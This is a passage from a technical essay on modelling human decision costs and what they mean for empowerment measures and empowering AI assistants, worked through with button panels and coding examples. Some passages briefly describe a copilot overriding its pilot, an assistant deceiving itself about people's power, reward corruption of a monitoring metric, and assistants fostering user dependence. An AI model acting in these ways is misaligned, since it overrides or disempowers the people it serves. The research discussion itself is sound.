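These calculated figures show why one kind of change is not enough. Doubling the reward separates a fixed price from the other two models, but not an inference budget from a hard limit in bits. Changing the diagram so that each inspection rules out half the buttons separates those two, because it reduces the steps without changing the bits. The 7-button panel instead changes the bits and leaves the steps nearly the same. Finding the right button there by tracing single wires takes 3.9 inspections on average, about the same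 as the four needed to find the button on a 16-button panel by halving, but only 2.8 bits instead of 4.

Giving the models equal numbers of parameters would not be enough to make the comparison fair. The budget model does well on the third panel only because the researcher has specified what an inspection can reveal. A defender of information costs could reasonably ask to use the same knowledge, for instance by setting a lower cost per bit for the better diagram. One solution is to let every model use measurements of the interface made before the test, such as how long people take to trace a wire or how often they confuse two labels. Researchers would then have to fix the default policy, the possible mental operations, and the rules for turning these measurements into costs before seeing any choices on the new panels.

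The scoring method also matters. Jacob and colleagues report how often a model's most likely prediction was correct. On the 7-button panel, all three models give the coffee button the highest probability, so they would get the same score whatever people did. An assistant needs the probabilities, because a person who succeeds 46% of the time may want help that someone who succeeds 71% of the time doesn't. Researchers could instead score each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If people really succeed 71% of the time, the budget model would score an average of 0.1 bits per trial higher than the fixed-price model. After 100 independent trials, each with new wiring, the odds in its favour would typically be about 1,000 to 1.

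The comparison should also include models with both kinds of limit, since people may well have both. For example, *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models a person as trying to find a short program that generates a sequence. A memory limit restricts the length of the programs they retain, and separate computation limits restrict how many candidate programs they can consider and how many earlier choices they can revise. Fitting the limits separately could show whether one adds anything once the other is in the model, although a combined model would need a penalty for its extra parameters.

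Better predictions don't always lead to better help, because a model might predict most of a person's actions correctly but miss the few where help would matter. Researchers could therefore randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in their model of the user, and measure how well people do with each. They should include an assistant that follows a simple rule, since one such rule, revealing the most extreme values, gave people more than half the benefit of the model-based nudge.

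## Do the two kinds of cost give different estimates of a person's empowerment?

Neither kind of cost changes a person's empowerment, because empowerment doesn't depend on how the person actually chooses. At either 16-button panel, the person's empowerment is 4 bits under an information cost, a computation cost or no cost.

A modeller can make the estimate reflect a cost either by restricting the actions that count towards empowerment or by switching to a measure that depends on how the person chooses, such as individual power.

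### Restricting the actions that count

In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv added an information limit to the usual calculation of empowerment. They thought it implausible that any organism could consider every possible sequence of actions, as that calculation requires. Their simulated agent moves one square at a time around a grid with walls. It can examine all the short sequences of moves but can remember only a few.

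In one example, 64 sequences of three moves lead to 16 squares. With a limit of 4 bits, the agent keeps 16 sequences, one for each square, and loses no empowerment. With a limit of 3.58 bits, it keeps 12 and loses its routes to four squares, each of which it could have reached in several ways. In another example, with sequences of six moves and a limit of 2 bits, it keeps four sequences out of 4,096, each of which is the only route to its final square.

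The agent groups sequences of moves that have similar results, so that the groups preserve as much information as possible about where it ends up. It remembers the most typical sequence in each group. By extending only these 16 sequences, it can also build plans of 15 moves after examining 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion.

On the panels, a limit of 2 bits would leave the person with four buttons and 2 bits of empowerment, with or without labels. The limit restricts how many actions someone can remember but doesn't account for how hard it is to find the right one. It also favours places that a searching person would tend to miss, since someone trying sequences at random would rarely find the only route to a square. Anthony and colleagues used the method to pick out useful patterns of action, and say this meant no longer computing empowerment as a measure of how desirable a state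 is.

A modeller can also limit which plans count. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which includes only the sequences of actions that fit a starting budget. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes earlier work in which researchers evaluated a random subset of plans, because 12 options at each of 15 steps gave about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ plans. This limit comes from the computer doing the calculation, not from the agent.

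A budget for plans doesn't distinguish the panels either. Pressing the seventh button takes no thought, so a budget that allows one press allows any of the 16. The hard part is working out which button makes coffee, and empowerment doesn't measure that difficulty because its definition doesn't include goals.

However, a person's empowerment can depend on what they know. Salge and colleagues define contextual empowerment for an agent that has partial knowledge of the state of the world. Suppose someone has traced three wires on the unlabelled panel and knows what those three buttons do. The other 13 are interchangeable to them. They can send four distinct messages, one with each known button and one by pressing any of the rest, so they have 2 bits of empowerment. Someone who has traced n wires has log₂(n + 1) bits, which rises from zero with no wires traced to 4 bits with 15. Empowerment then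 reflects a computation limit, but only because the modeller has specified how many wires the person can trace.

### Habit and Boltzmann choice

A cost affects individual power by changing C, the person's chance of reaching each goal. Heitzig and Potham leave the model of the person's choices open, but the earlier version of their theory uses a mixture of habit and deliberate choice:

P(a|s, g) = ν · p0(a|s, g) + (1 − ν) · Boltzmann(a|s, g, β).

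With probability ν, the person acts out of habit, following a default policy p0 that may reflect social norms. Otherwise they follow the Boltzmann rule with inverse temperature β. Each of ν, p0 and β can vary with the situation s and the goal g. Heitzig and Potham point out that if β varies by situation, an AI system that tries to increase people's power has a reason to prefer situations in which they choose more reliably.

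Habit works differently here than in the information model, where a high enough β can override it. In the mixture, habit takes over in a fixed share of cases, however well the person reasons the rest of the time. For example, suppose someone at the labelled panel presses the coffee button out of habit 10% of the time and otherwise never errs. They always get coffee when they want it, but get any other outcome only 90% of the time. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, their power is

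log₂(1 + 15 · 0.9²) = 3.72 bits,

compared with 4 bits without the habit.

The Boltzmann part uses the values that the person expects, which may be wrong. In the earlier version of the theory, people are cautious and expect the worst. If the AI system could respond to unlabelled buttons in any way, those buttons all look equally useless to them, so they pick at random whatever their β. The system then calculates the person's chance of success from what it would really do. The theory can therefore distinguish labelled from unlabelled buttons without changing β, but it doesn't model how the person could work out what the buttons do.

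### Power on the panels

If a person has the same chance p of reaching each of k goals, then with ζ = 2 and no discounting their individual power is

I = log₂(k · p²) = log₂ k + 2 log₂ p.

On a 16-button panel this is 4 bits, minus a penalty for unreliability. Each halving of the success rate costs 2 bits.

If the person values the buttons by what they really do, the information model with β = 5 gives p = 91% on both panels. The penalty is 0.28 bits, so the person's estimated power is 3.72 bits on each panel.

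For the computation model, suppose the person has enough time to trace three wires or read all the labels. At the labelled panel they always succeed, so their power is 4 bits. At the unlabelled panel they succeed a quarter of the time, so their power is 4 − 4 = 0 bits, the same as for someone who can always reach one goal but no others.

Power can also be negative. Someone who guesses among 16 unlabelled buttons has a power of −4 bits. Heitzig and Potham's later version rules out negative values by requiring at least one possible goal to hold in every state, including the starting one. They drop this requirement when comparing their measure with empowerment, as do the calculations here.

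The next table adds two smaller panels. All the figures are in bits.

| Panel | Empowerment | Power with β = 5 | Power with time to trace three wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 labelled buttons | 4 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 16 unlabelled buttons | 4 | 3.72 | 0 |
| 8 unlabelled buttons | 3 | 2.87 | 1 |
| 4 labelled buttons | 2 | 1.94 | 2 |

The two models give different rankings of the panels by how much power a person has. In the information model with β = 5, 16 unlabelled buttons give the person 3.72 bits and 4 labelled ones give 1.94. In the computation model, the 16 buttons give 0 bits and the 4 give 2. Removing eight of the 16 unlabelled buttons lowers the person's power in the information model but raises it in the computation model.

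The reversal between 16 unlabelled and 4 labelled buttons occurs for any ζ between 1 and about 18. At ζ = 1 the computation model rates the two panels equally, because four certain goals then count the same as 16 goals that each have a one in four chance. Heitzig and Potham exclude ζ = 1 with an axiom they call reliability preference, under which moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.

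The reversal depends on the person's limits. Someone with time to trace seven wires has 2 bits of power at the unlabelled 16-button panel, the same as at the panel with four labels. Someone with more time has more power there. In the information model, 16 buttons are better than 4 only if β is above ln 9 (about 2.20).

Heitzig and Potham prove a general result that explains the information model's preference. When people follow the Boltzmann rule and each button leads to a different goal, power is highest with about

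(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

buttons. For β = 5 and ζ = 2 this is about 147, so a panel with 16 is still far too small. In the computation model, someone who can trace n wires has the most power on an unlabelled panel with n + 1 buttons, the largest number they can sort out completely. For n = 3, that is four buttons.

A constant cost per inspection makes the two models' estimates differ even more than a time limit does. When the cost rises above 1/9, the person switches from a full search to guessing, and their power drops from 4 to −4 bits. In the information model, power rises smoothly from −4 to 4 bits as β increases.

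Individual power depends on success but not on effort. Someone who has to trace wires for an hour has the same 4 bits of power as someone who reads a label, as long as both always succeed and there is no discounting. With discounting, effort lowers power through delay. If each inspection lowers the value of success by 5%, a person who searches the whole unlabelled panel has 2.83 bits instead of 4.

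The estimate also depends on when the modeller measures power. A person with time to trace three wires has 0 bits of power before they start, because they have a one in four chance of reaching each of the 16 goals. Once they have traced three wires and run out of time, they are certain to be able to reach three goals and have a 1 in 13 chance of reaching each of the other 13. Their power rises to 1.62 bits because ζ = 2 gives more weight to certainty, but this is still less than the 2 bits they would have with four labelled buttons.

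### Using a different β for each panel

A defender of the information model could again use a different β for each panel, as Heitzig and Potham allow. With β = 1.61 at the unlabelled panel, the person succeeds a quarter of the time and has 0 bits of power, as in the computation model. Their power at the labelled panel approaches 4 bits as its β increases.

Changing the default policy can have a similar effect. The modeller could keep β at 1.61 for both panels and assume that labels draw people towards the right button before they deliberate. If the default gives the right labelled button a probability of 66%, the person succeeds 91% of the time and has 3.72 bits of empowerment. This reasonably describes someone who reads labels without effort.

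At least one of these adjustments is necessary, because no single β can reproduce the computation model's ranking. The computation model ranks 4 labelled buttons between the two 16-button panels, but with one β and a uniform default, those two panels always tie. Heitzig and Potham's cautious expectations also produce the same order as the computation model without changing β. With β = 5, they give 3.72 bits for 16 labelled buttons, 1.94 for 4 labelled buttons and −4 for 16 unlabelled ones.

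When the interface changes, the information model needs a new value of β. Someone could estimate that value by watching people use the new panel, but the model doesn't predict it. Suppose a designer improves the wiring diagram so that each inspection rules out half of the remaining buttons. After three inspections, two buttons are left, so the person succeeds half the time and has 2 bits of power. To match this, the information model needs a β of 2.71 instead of 1.61. With the old diagram, it needs a β of 1.95 for eight unlabelled buttons and an unlimited β for four. The cautious model leaves power at −4 bits for both diagrams, because in that model the person can't learn anything from either.

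The computation model also requires measuring how long an inspection takes and what it reveals, but a designer can do this before anyone has used the panel to pursue a goal. If people notice a pattern in the wiring that the modeller missed, its estimate of their empowerment will be too low.

People probably also make slips at the labelled panel, which the computation model leaves out. A combined model could let someone trace three wires and then choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, based on what they have learned. This model gives 3.72 bits for the labelled panel and −0.31 bits for the unlabelled one. Here, the computation limit causes most of the difference between the panels, and the information cost causes most of the lost power at the labelled panel.

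Without discounting, the two kinds of cost give the same estimate of a person's power whenever they give the same chance of success for every goal. This is because, under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, power depends only on capabilities, which depend only on how likely different courses of events are. For example, a person who uses rejection sampling at β = 3 makes the same choices as one who has an information cost per bit. Both have 2.39 bits of power on a 16-button panel, although the first makes 9.2 draws on average. The estimates are also close when neither limit matters much, as when a careful user has a few clearly labelled options.

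### Power, revealed goals and empowerment

Uncertainty about which model to use could matter less if power and empowerment bounded each other. Heitzig and Potham prove that power in a one-step choice is at least as large as empowerment if ζ = 1, every final outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the best action. This no longer holds for someone who makes mistakes. In the labelled panel with β = 5 and ζ = 1, power is 3.86 bits and empowerment is 4 bits.

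Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a relationship that survives mistakes, using a third quantity that they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and what then happens, or how many bits an observer could learn about the goal by watching. Their main theorem is

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to events ≤ empowerment,

where B is a lower limit calculated from individual power.

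On the right-hand side of the chain, events can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions convey, because the goal can affect events only through those actions. People also react to events, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on what comes later. Empowerment is the maximum of this influence over the ways the person could behave, so the influence of their actual behaviour can't exceed it.

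For the left-hand side, imagine an observer who assumes that whatever happened was what the person wanted. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. If there are N equally likely goals and no outcome satisfies two of them, the observer is wrong with probability at most

e = 1 − 2^I / N.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this error rate into a limit on how uncertain the observer can remain. The result is

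B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, B is zero. The next table applies the chain to a single press with 16 possible goals.

| Model of the person | Panel | B | Goal revelation | Information from actions to events | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | Either | 2.65 | 3.20 | 4 | 4 |
| Time to trace three wires | Labelled | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
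| Time to trace three wires | Unlabelled | 0 | 0.26 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the person's mistakes account for the 0.80 bits between goal revelation and the information from actions to events. A mistaken press changes the world as much as a correct one, but an observer learns nothing about the goal from it. The gap between 2.65 and 3.20 arises because ζ = 2 makes power lower than the average success rate alone would. With ζ = 1, B would also be 3.20, because Fano's inequality is exact when mistakes are spread evenly over the other outcomes.

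These implications hold in only one direction. High power guarantees that events reveal something about a person's goal, but high empowerment guarantees neither this nor power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how the reverse can fail with the board of irrelevant toggles and the swapped wires described earlier.

They also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, each with eight actions and five possible goals. The modelled person always took the best action. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best of 50 situations 58% of the time, while goal revelation and B agreed 42% of the time. The measures can therefore disagree even when the person has no cognitive limits. These situations made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and none of the wires were swapped.

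### When the model of the person is wrong

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their lower limit applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only if the model is accurate. For example, suppose an assistant assumes β = 5 for someone at the unlabelled panel who actually has time to trace only three wires. The assistant would calculate that the person's actions reveal at least 2.65 bits about their goal, when they reveal only 0.26. It would also estimate the person's power at 3.72 bits instead of 0.

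On these panels, underestimating the person's ability is less misleading than overestimating it. If the assistant assumes the person has time for only three wires, but they already know the whole layout, B is zero while they actually reveal 4 bits. B is still a correct lower limit in that case, although a useless one. Overestimating their ability makes the limit false.

Empowerment still sets an upper limit when the model of the person is wrong, provided the model of the panel is right, because it covers every way of acting. But it is 4 bits in every row of the table, so it can't reveal the error. Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that training in their own approach could produce a world model that is "convenient" but inaccurate, particularly about people's behaviour. This could lead an AI system into wishful thinking about how much power people have.

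One check is to measure how often people succeed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower limit on goal revelation from two statistics. One is P, the share of attempts that achieve the goal the person was pursuing. The other is K, the average number of possible goals that an attempt satisfies, intended or not. The limit is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events, success at the observed rate P and success at the chance rate K/N:

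P · log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) · log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

Each press satisfies one goal, so the chance rate on a 16-button panel is 1/16. The limit is 0.26 bits if people at the unlabelled panel succeed 25% of the time and 3.20 bits if they succeed 91% of the time. In this example, both figures equal the true goal revelation, and calculating them requires neither a β nor an inference budget.

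Someone still has to find out which goal each person was pursuing, perhaps by asking them. The statistics also describe only the interface that people have used, so a designer who wants to know whether new labels or a new diagram would help still needs a model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the check should only be used for monitoring, because rewarding a system for a good score would corrupt the measurement.

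### Whether skill should count at all

Some researchers would keep a person's limits out of the measure. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, a study of how efficiently AI agents and robots use energy, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) treat empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment, "not meant to score a particular controller implementation". A controller may use less than the full capacity, but the capacity still describes what the body and its surroundings make possible. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) similarly say in the abstract of *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that the measure reflects the properties of the agent's "apparatus".

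There are good reasons to apply the same view to people. A novice and an expert at the same panel have the same buttons, and it can be useful to know what the panel offers regardless of who uses it. If someone's individual power falls, the number alone doesn't show whether the panel got worse or the person got tired. Empowerment also doesn't depend on a model of the person, which could be wrong. A designer could use both measures. At the unlabelled panel, the difference between 4 bits of empowerment and 0 bits of individual power shows how much labels or training could help.

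Adding labels to the panel changes the person's situation, not their skill, yet empowerment stays at 4 bits. Contextual empowerment handles this case better because it rises from zero to 4 bits when the labels are added, without assuming anything about how well the person chooses.

But if contextual empowerment counts everything a person can see, it also gives 4 bits for an unlabelled panel with a wiring diagram, however tangled the wires are.

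Takahashi and Hayashi include costs in one version of their measure, which is the most information an agent can send through its actions while keeping the expected energy cost within a budget. By default, they count the energy used for computing as well as for moving, if the channel needs it. This version still gives both panels the same value. Suppose a press uses one unit of energy and doing nothing uses none. With an average budget of half a unit, the person can send 3 bits on either panel by doing nothing half the time and otherwise pressing a random button. They don't need to trace any wires, because the measure doesn't require them to get what they want.

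The measure could distinguish a clear diagram from a tangled one only if it included how many wires a person can trace in the time available. That number depends on both the diagram and the person reading it.

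## What would an empowering assistant do differently under each model?

An assistant that tries to empower people has to assume something about how well they choose, even if only implicitly. Researchers have built several such assistants, and none includes a computation cost in its training goal.

### Two early assistants

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. For tests with real users, they did not compute empowerment exactly but estimated it quickly by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. This estimate needs no model of the person's goals or limits.

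In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment always enabled them to reach their goal, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, with every square as a candidate, succeeded only half the time because it sometimes put a block on the goal. When it had only two candidates and one was correct, it always succeeded, in 2.6 steps.

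In a second test, 20 people landed a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that shared the controls. They succeeded 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the empowerment estimate and 17% when it didn't. If the estimate had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the random actions with the person's own, defining effective empowerment as the mutual information between the actions a person takes and later states. They proved that increasing it raises a lower bound on the person's average reward if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, might have any of a wide range of aims, and has a long enough horizon. In one layout of a simulated kitchen game, their assistant helped a simulated cook score 91 points, compared with 69 for a helper that acted at random. They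 did not test the assistant with real people.

For a single press, effective empowerment is the information from actions to events, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place between goal revelation and empowerment. It is 4 bits on both panels, so an assistant trained to maximise it gets as much credit for the person's guesses and slips as for presses that serve their goal.

### Training on predictable text

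Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. To illustrate their method, suppose a programmer is writing a program that turns electricity readings into bills. The program begins with standard lines that open a file, then sets the billing period to a day, week, month or year. Later, it has to call one of 16 functions in an old library, each of which applies a different tariff and has an uninformative name.

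The assistant suggests some text, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and writes some more. The programmer's effective empowerment is the information that their next token (a word or part of one) carries about the later text:

I(next token; later text | text so far) = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | later text, text so far).

The last term is never negative, so effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the next token. If the next token is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the rest. But a token that is hard to predict may also give little influence, as when nothing later depends on the wording of a comment.

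Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy with a language model. Starting from a random point in a finished program, they find the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η.

They train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 80%, so the assistant would write the lines that open the file and stop before the billing period, which has four equally likely values. With η = 4, the probability only has to exceed 1/16, so the training text would also include the billing period. The threshold determines whether the assistant leaves the choice of billing period to the programmer.

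### Simulated and real programmers

A language model played the programmer in the main experiments. It also wrote the solutions to 4,138 problems that Ellis and colleagues used for training. They compared their method, at η = 0.32, with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of 554 competition problems that each programmer-assistant pair solved.

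| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Predictability rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The rule did best in all six pairs, although the two-point lead in the fourth row could be due to chance. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning, which these figures do not support. None of the comparisons includes the simulated programmer working alone.

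Ellis and colleagues also scored each correct solution as

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

and each incorrect one as zero. This is a computation cost, with prices that they chose themselves: writing 100 tokens lowers the score by about 5% and reading 100 lowers it by 1%. Their assistant had the best average score in every pair, but they used this cost only to evaluate the assistants, not to train them.

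In a separate study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes alone on one of two Python problems, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used the predictability rule with η = 4. The other was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen people (78%) said they would enjoy using the first assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the first.

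People clearly preferred the first assistant, but it isn't clear why. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the second made 333, averaging 82. People had about a third as much text to read with the first assistant, and may have preferred it just for that. The acceptance rates imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the first assistant and 21 from the second. Comparing the first assistant with one whose suggestions were equally short and infrequent would have shown whether stopping at the right place mattered. After 25 minutes on the problem, people also probably knew much of what they wanted to write, which is when predictable suggestions are most useful.

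### When predictable text saves work

According to the lay summary of a later version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, people like an assistant that completes the "easy tasks" and leaves them the interesting work. But the rule selects text by how probable it is rather than by how much work it takes. The next table uses invented figures for the billing program and a threshold of 80%.

| Part of the program | Probability of the text | Work for the programmer | Who writes it |
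|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that open the file | 95% | A minute of typing | Assistant |
| A closing bracket | 99% | Almost none | Assistant |
| A test for leap years | 90% | Several minutes of thought | Assistant |
| Billing period | 25% | None, because they have already decided | Programmer |
| Tariff function | 6% | Up to 15 functions to read | Programmer |

The rule saves effort on the file and the leap years, and rightly leaves the billing period alone. It saves almost no effort on the bracket, and on the tariff function it leaves the programmer to do the most laborious part of the job.

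Accepting text also takes effort. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) measured how long programmers spent checking suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, including after they accepted them. The median was 6.5 seconds and the mean was 15.2. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an experienced programmer who already knew what to write stopped to see whether the assistant had suggested something better. Checking a suggested closing bracket can take longer than typing one.

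*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) derives a rule from these times. An assistant should show a suggestion if the programmer's chance of accepting it is greater than

(time to check it + any delay) / (time to write the code without it − time to edit it).

If checking takes 6.5 seconds and nothing needs editing, the threshold is 11% for a line that takes a minute to type. For a bracket that takes a second to type, the threshold is above 100%, so the assistant should not suggest it. If finding the tariff function takes ten minutes and checking a suggested one takes a minute, the threshold is 10%. A random guess among the 16 functions is less likely than that to be right, but if the assistant could narrow them down to four, it should suggest one, which would have a 25% chance of being right. Under the predictability rule, the assistant would suggest nothing unless it was 80% sure.

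A rejected suggestion can still be useful, though the time-based rule treats it as worthless. *Grounded Copilot* also found that suggestions sometimes alerted programmers to a case they had overlooked. An assistant that suggests only what the programmer was about to write gives up this benefit.

The predictability rule also depends on the ability of the language model that estimates the probabilities. The correct leap-year test follows from the calendar, but a weak model might still give it a low probability. The estimate therefore resembles the usable information of Xu and colleagues, with the language model as the limited observer. Ellis and colleagues used small models and did not give the estimator the problem statement. A much stronger model given the statement might predict nearly the whole program, including parts that would take the programmer hours to write. The same rule would then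 train the assistant to write nearly everything.

An assistant could look for direct signs of effort instead. *Need Help?* (2024) distinguishes between acceleration, when programmers know what they want to write, and exploration, when they are still working it out. Its assistant uses timers to estimate which mode a programmer is in. The timers are based partly on a pilot study with four people, who seemed to pause for about five seconds in normal coding. A much longer pause before the tariff function would suggest that the programmer is searching, whether or not the answer is predictable.

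### The help that each cost rewards

Suppose the programmer picks the right tariff function a little over half the time. The information-cost model with β = 3 predicts 57%, and the computation-cost model with time to read eight functions predicts 56%. Both fit the programmer's accuracy, but they make different predictions about what would help. The figures below are calculated, with β and the reading time held fixed.

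| Help from the assistant | Success with an information cost | Success with a computation cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 56% |
| Describe each function in a few words, so that reading all 16 takes no longer than reading eight did | 57% | 100% |
| Hide eight functions that the programmer doesn't need | 74% | 100% |
| Preselect a function that is right half the time | 68% | 77% |

The third row assumes that, with an information cost, the preselected function gets half of the default probability and the other functions share the rest. With a computation cost, the programmer reads the preselected function first.

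In the information model, providing descriptions, or running every function on a sample reading and showing the resulting bills, has no effect unless the modeller also lowers the cost per bit. In the computation model, both kinds of help replace a long inspection with a short one. Someone who forgets which functions they have read, and picks one to read at random each time, succeeds only 44% of the time with eight picks. A list of the functions already read would bring this back up to 56%.

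Good defaults help under both models, but a bad one does more harm with an information cost. The programmer is drawn towards the preselected function, so if it is wrong, success falls from 57% to 41%. With a computation cost, the programmer wastes one reading and success falls from 56% to 53%.

Under an information cost, an assistant can also help by removing distinctions the programmer has to make. If the library has separate functions for four equally common types of customer, a programmer who always calls the right one uses 2 bits per call. A single function that detects the type would reduce this to zero. Under a computation cost, the change helps only if finding out the customer's type takes work. An assistant that assumes an information cost would therefore merge functions and reorder menus, while one that assumes a computation cost would write documentation.

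### Overrating and underrating people

Suppose the library is larger, and the assistant decides how many functions to show. Each function serves a different possible goal, and the assistant uses Heitzig and Potham's measure of power with ζ = 2. As the previous section explained, the best number to show is about e^β − 1 if the programmer follows the Boltzmann rule, and one more than the number they can read if time is the limit. The table shows what happens when the assistant misjudges the programmer.

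| Programmer's real limit | What the assistant assumes | Functions shown | Power (bits) | Power with the best number (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | β = 3 | 19 | −1.61 | 0.10 |
| β = 3 | β = 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| Time to read 3 | Time to read 8 | 9 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Time to read 8 | Time to read 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.17 |

Overrating the programmer, which gives them functions they can't use, loses about as much as underrating them, which hides functions they could have used. But underrating can be harder to discover. A programmer with time to read eight functions and one with time to read three both always succeed when they see only four, so the assistant never gets evidence that it has underrated anyone. An assistant that assumes β = 1 could notice its mistake, because it expects 73% success with two functions and sees 95%.

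For irreversible actions, overrating people's reliability can be much worse than underrating it. Heitzig and Potham analyse how often an assistant should ask for confirmation before obeying an order, if people slip at a known rate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it should ask once if people slip 10% of the time. If it assumes they slip only 1% of the time, it obeys without asking, which lowers the person's capability from 0.96 to 0.89. The opposite mistake, asking one unnecessary question of someone who slips 1% of the time, lowers capability by less than 0.001.

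Hiding functions may also affect other people who use the library. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user in a grid world shared with a bystander. The bystander's effective empowerment fell in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Even on the same layouts, the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective. So an assistant with an accurate model of its user can still take options away from someone else.

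### Losing skill

Neither cost on its own discourages an assistant from letting the programmer's skill decline. With a computation cost, suppose checking the assistant's answer takes as much effort as reading one function. Learning how the library is organised takes as much effort as reading 12, and afterwards the programmer can find any function with one reading. If the assistant is always available, learning saves no effort, because checking an answer also takes one reading. If the assistant is sometimes down, an untrained programmer needs 8.44 readings on average to find one of the 16 functions, so by the second outage learning has saved more effort than it took.

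An information cost can make it optimal to rely on the assistant even more. Accepting every suggestion uses zero bits, because the response never depends on the situation. Suppose the programmer gains 1 for accepting a good suggestion or rejecting a bad one, and nothing otherwise. With β = 3, they should stop checking altogether once the assistant is right more than about 95% of the time.

What discourages dependence is a concern for what happens when help fails. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may at some point start acting at random, or even start minimising people's power. They present this as an addition to their theory, although they also expect the basic version to teach people useful skills. Their formula for long-term power gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For one person and one later moment, with the parameters that control this weight set to 1, it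 reduces to

L = −log₂ E[2^(−I)].

Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the programmer next needs one of the 16 functions, and that the programmer always succeeds with its help. If the programmer can read eight of the functions alone, L is 3.85 bits. If lack of practice leaves them able to read only three, L falls to 3.19 bits. An assistant that ignored the chance of being unavailable would calculate 4 bits in both cases and see no loss.

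Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to such losses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found severe disempowerment in only a small percentage of them, but potentially disempowering interactions probably numbered thousands a day. It warns that training for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment, and it calls for research that follows people over several sessions. A preference formed in 15 minutes, as in Ellis and colleagues' study, can't show whether an assistant weakens someone's skills.

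Letting β vary from state to state, as Heitzig and Potham did in the earlier version of their theory, could give the assistant a reason to teach. If β rises with practice, the assistant prefers states in which the programmer has learned the library. But it also prefers states in which the programmer only ever works on simple, familiar bills. The incentive is the same whether people choose well because they are more skilled or because their tasks are easier.

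The result also depends on how the assistant measures β. A programmer who accepts every suggestion from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will pick the right one of 16 functions 95% of the time, which fits a β of about 5.7. An assistant that estimated β from these choices would attribute its own accuracy to the programmer, and the estimate would stay high even if the programmer could no longer find any function alone. To measure the programmer's skill, the assistant would sometimes have to see them work without help.
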